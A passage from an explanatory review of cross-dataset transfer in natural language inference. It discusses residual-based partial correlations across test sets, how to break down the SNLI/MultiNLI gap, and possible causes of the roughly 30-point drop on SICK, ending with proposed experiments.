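A model that has learned the source better will usually do better elsewhere too, which makes any two targets look related. To remove this effect, they fitted a curve that predicts each target score from the source score, and kept only the differences:

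residual = actual target score − score predicted from the source

If the curve predicts 60% on HANS and the model scores 65%, the residual is +5 points. The partial correlation between two targets is the correlation between their residuals.

The partial correlations between test sets showed no consistent pattern. The correlation between the same two test sets could be positive for one model and negative for another, and neither larger models nor a different source made the results more regular. If reliance on one shortcut had caused most of the failures, a model that relied on it less would have done better than predicted on every target without the shortcut, and the partial correlations between those targets would have been positive.

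The study covers only one task, with at most 128 training examples and no neutral pairs, so results might be more regular with larger training sets. For now, its findings are a good reason to repeat each test on several targets before attributing the result to a property of the source.

### SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK

For SNLI and MultiNLI, the first two steps are mostly complete. BERT's raw gap of 4.9 points is a 5.7-point difference in target effects, with SNLI the easier target, minus a 0.8-point difference in source effects in SNLI's favour. MultiNLI therefore looks like the better source in the raw scores only because SNLI is the easier target. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used training sets of different sizes, but Boglioni and colleagues used equal-sized sets and found no consistent raw gap.

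SICK's native score of 86.7% lies between those of the other two datasets, so SICK isn't a hard target in general. Yet models trained on either of the other datasets score about 30 points lower on it. This negative remainder suggests a clash between SICK and both sources.

Some of the tests for single causes have been run on SICK. Results from hypothesis-only models make artefacts an unlikely explanation, and results from mixed training rule out a simple lack of data. The known corrections to SICK's labels are too few to account for the shortfall. The most extensive relabelling was done in Japanese, and the shortfall remained, but the annotators may not have applied SNLI's rule the way SNLI's workers did.

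The errors suggest more than one cause. BERT trained on MultiNLI answered "neutral" for a pair of sentences that SICK labels as entailment, one about a tan dog catching a tennis ball and the other about a dog with a tan coat doing the same. A difference in how the datasets label contradictions can't explain this mistake, because neither the model's answer nor SICK's label was contradiction.

The matrix still lacks a row for SICK as the source. A fair comparison would use about 4,400 training pairs from each dataset. If conventions are the main cause, the SICK-trained model should classify most of SNLI's entailments correctly but label many of its contradictions neutral. If coverage is the main cause, the errors should affect all three labels and be most common where SNLI uses words or constructions that SICK lacks.

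None of the studies above had English speakers relabel a random sample of SICK by SNLI's rule without seeing the old labels. This would directly measure how many of the 30 points come from what the annotators meant by "contradiction", and it would need only a few hundred pairs and no new model training.
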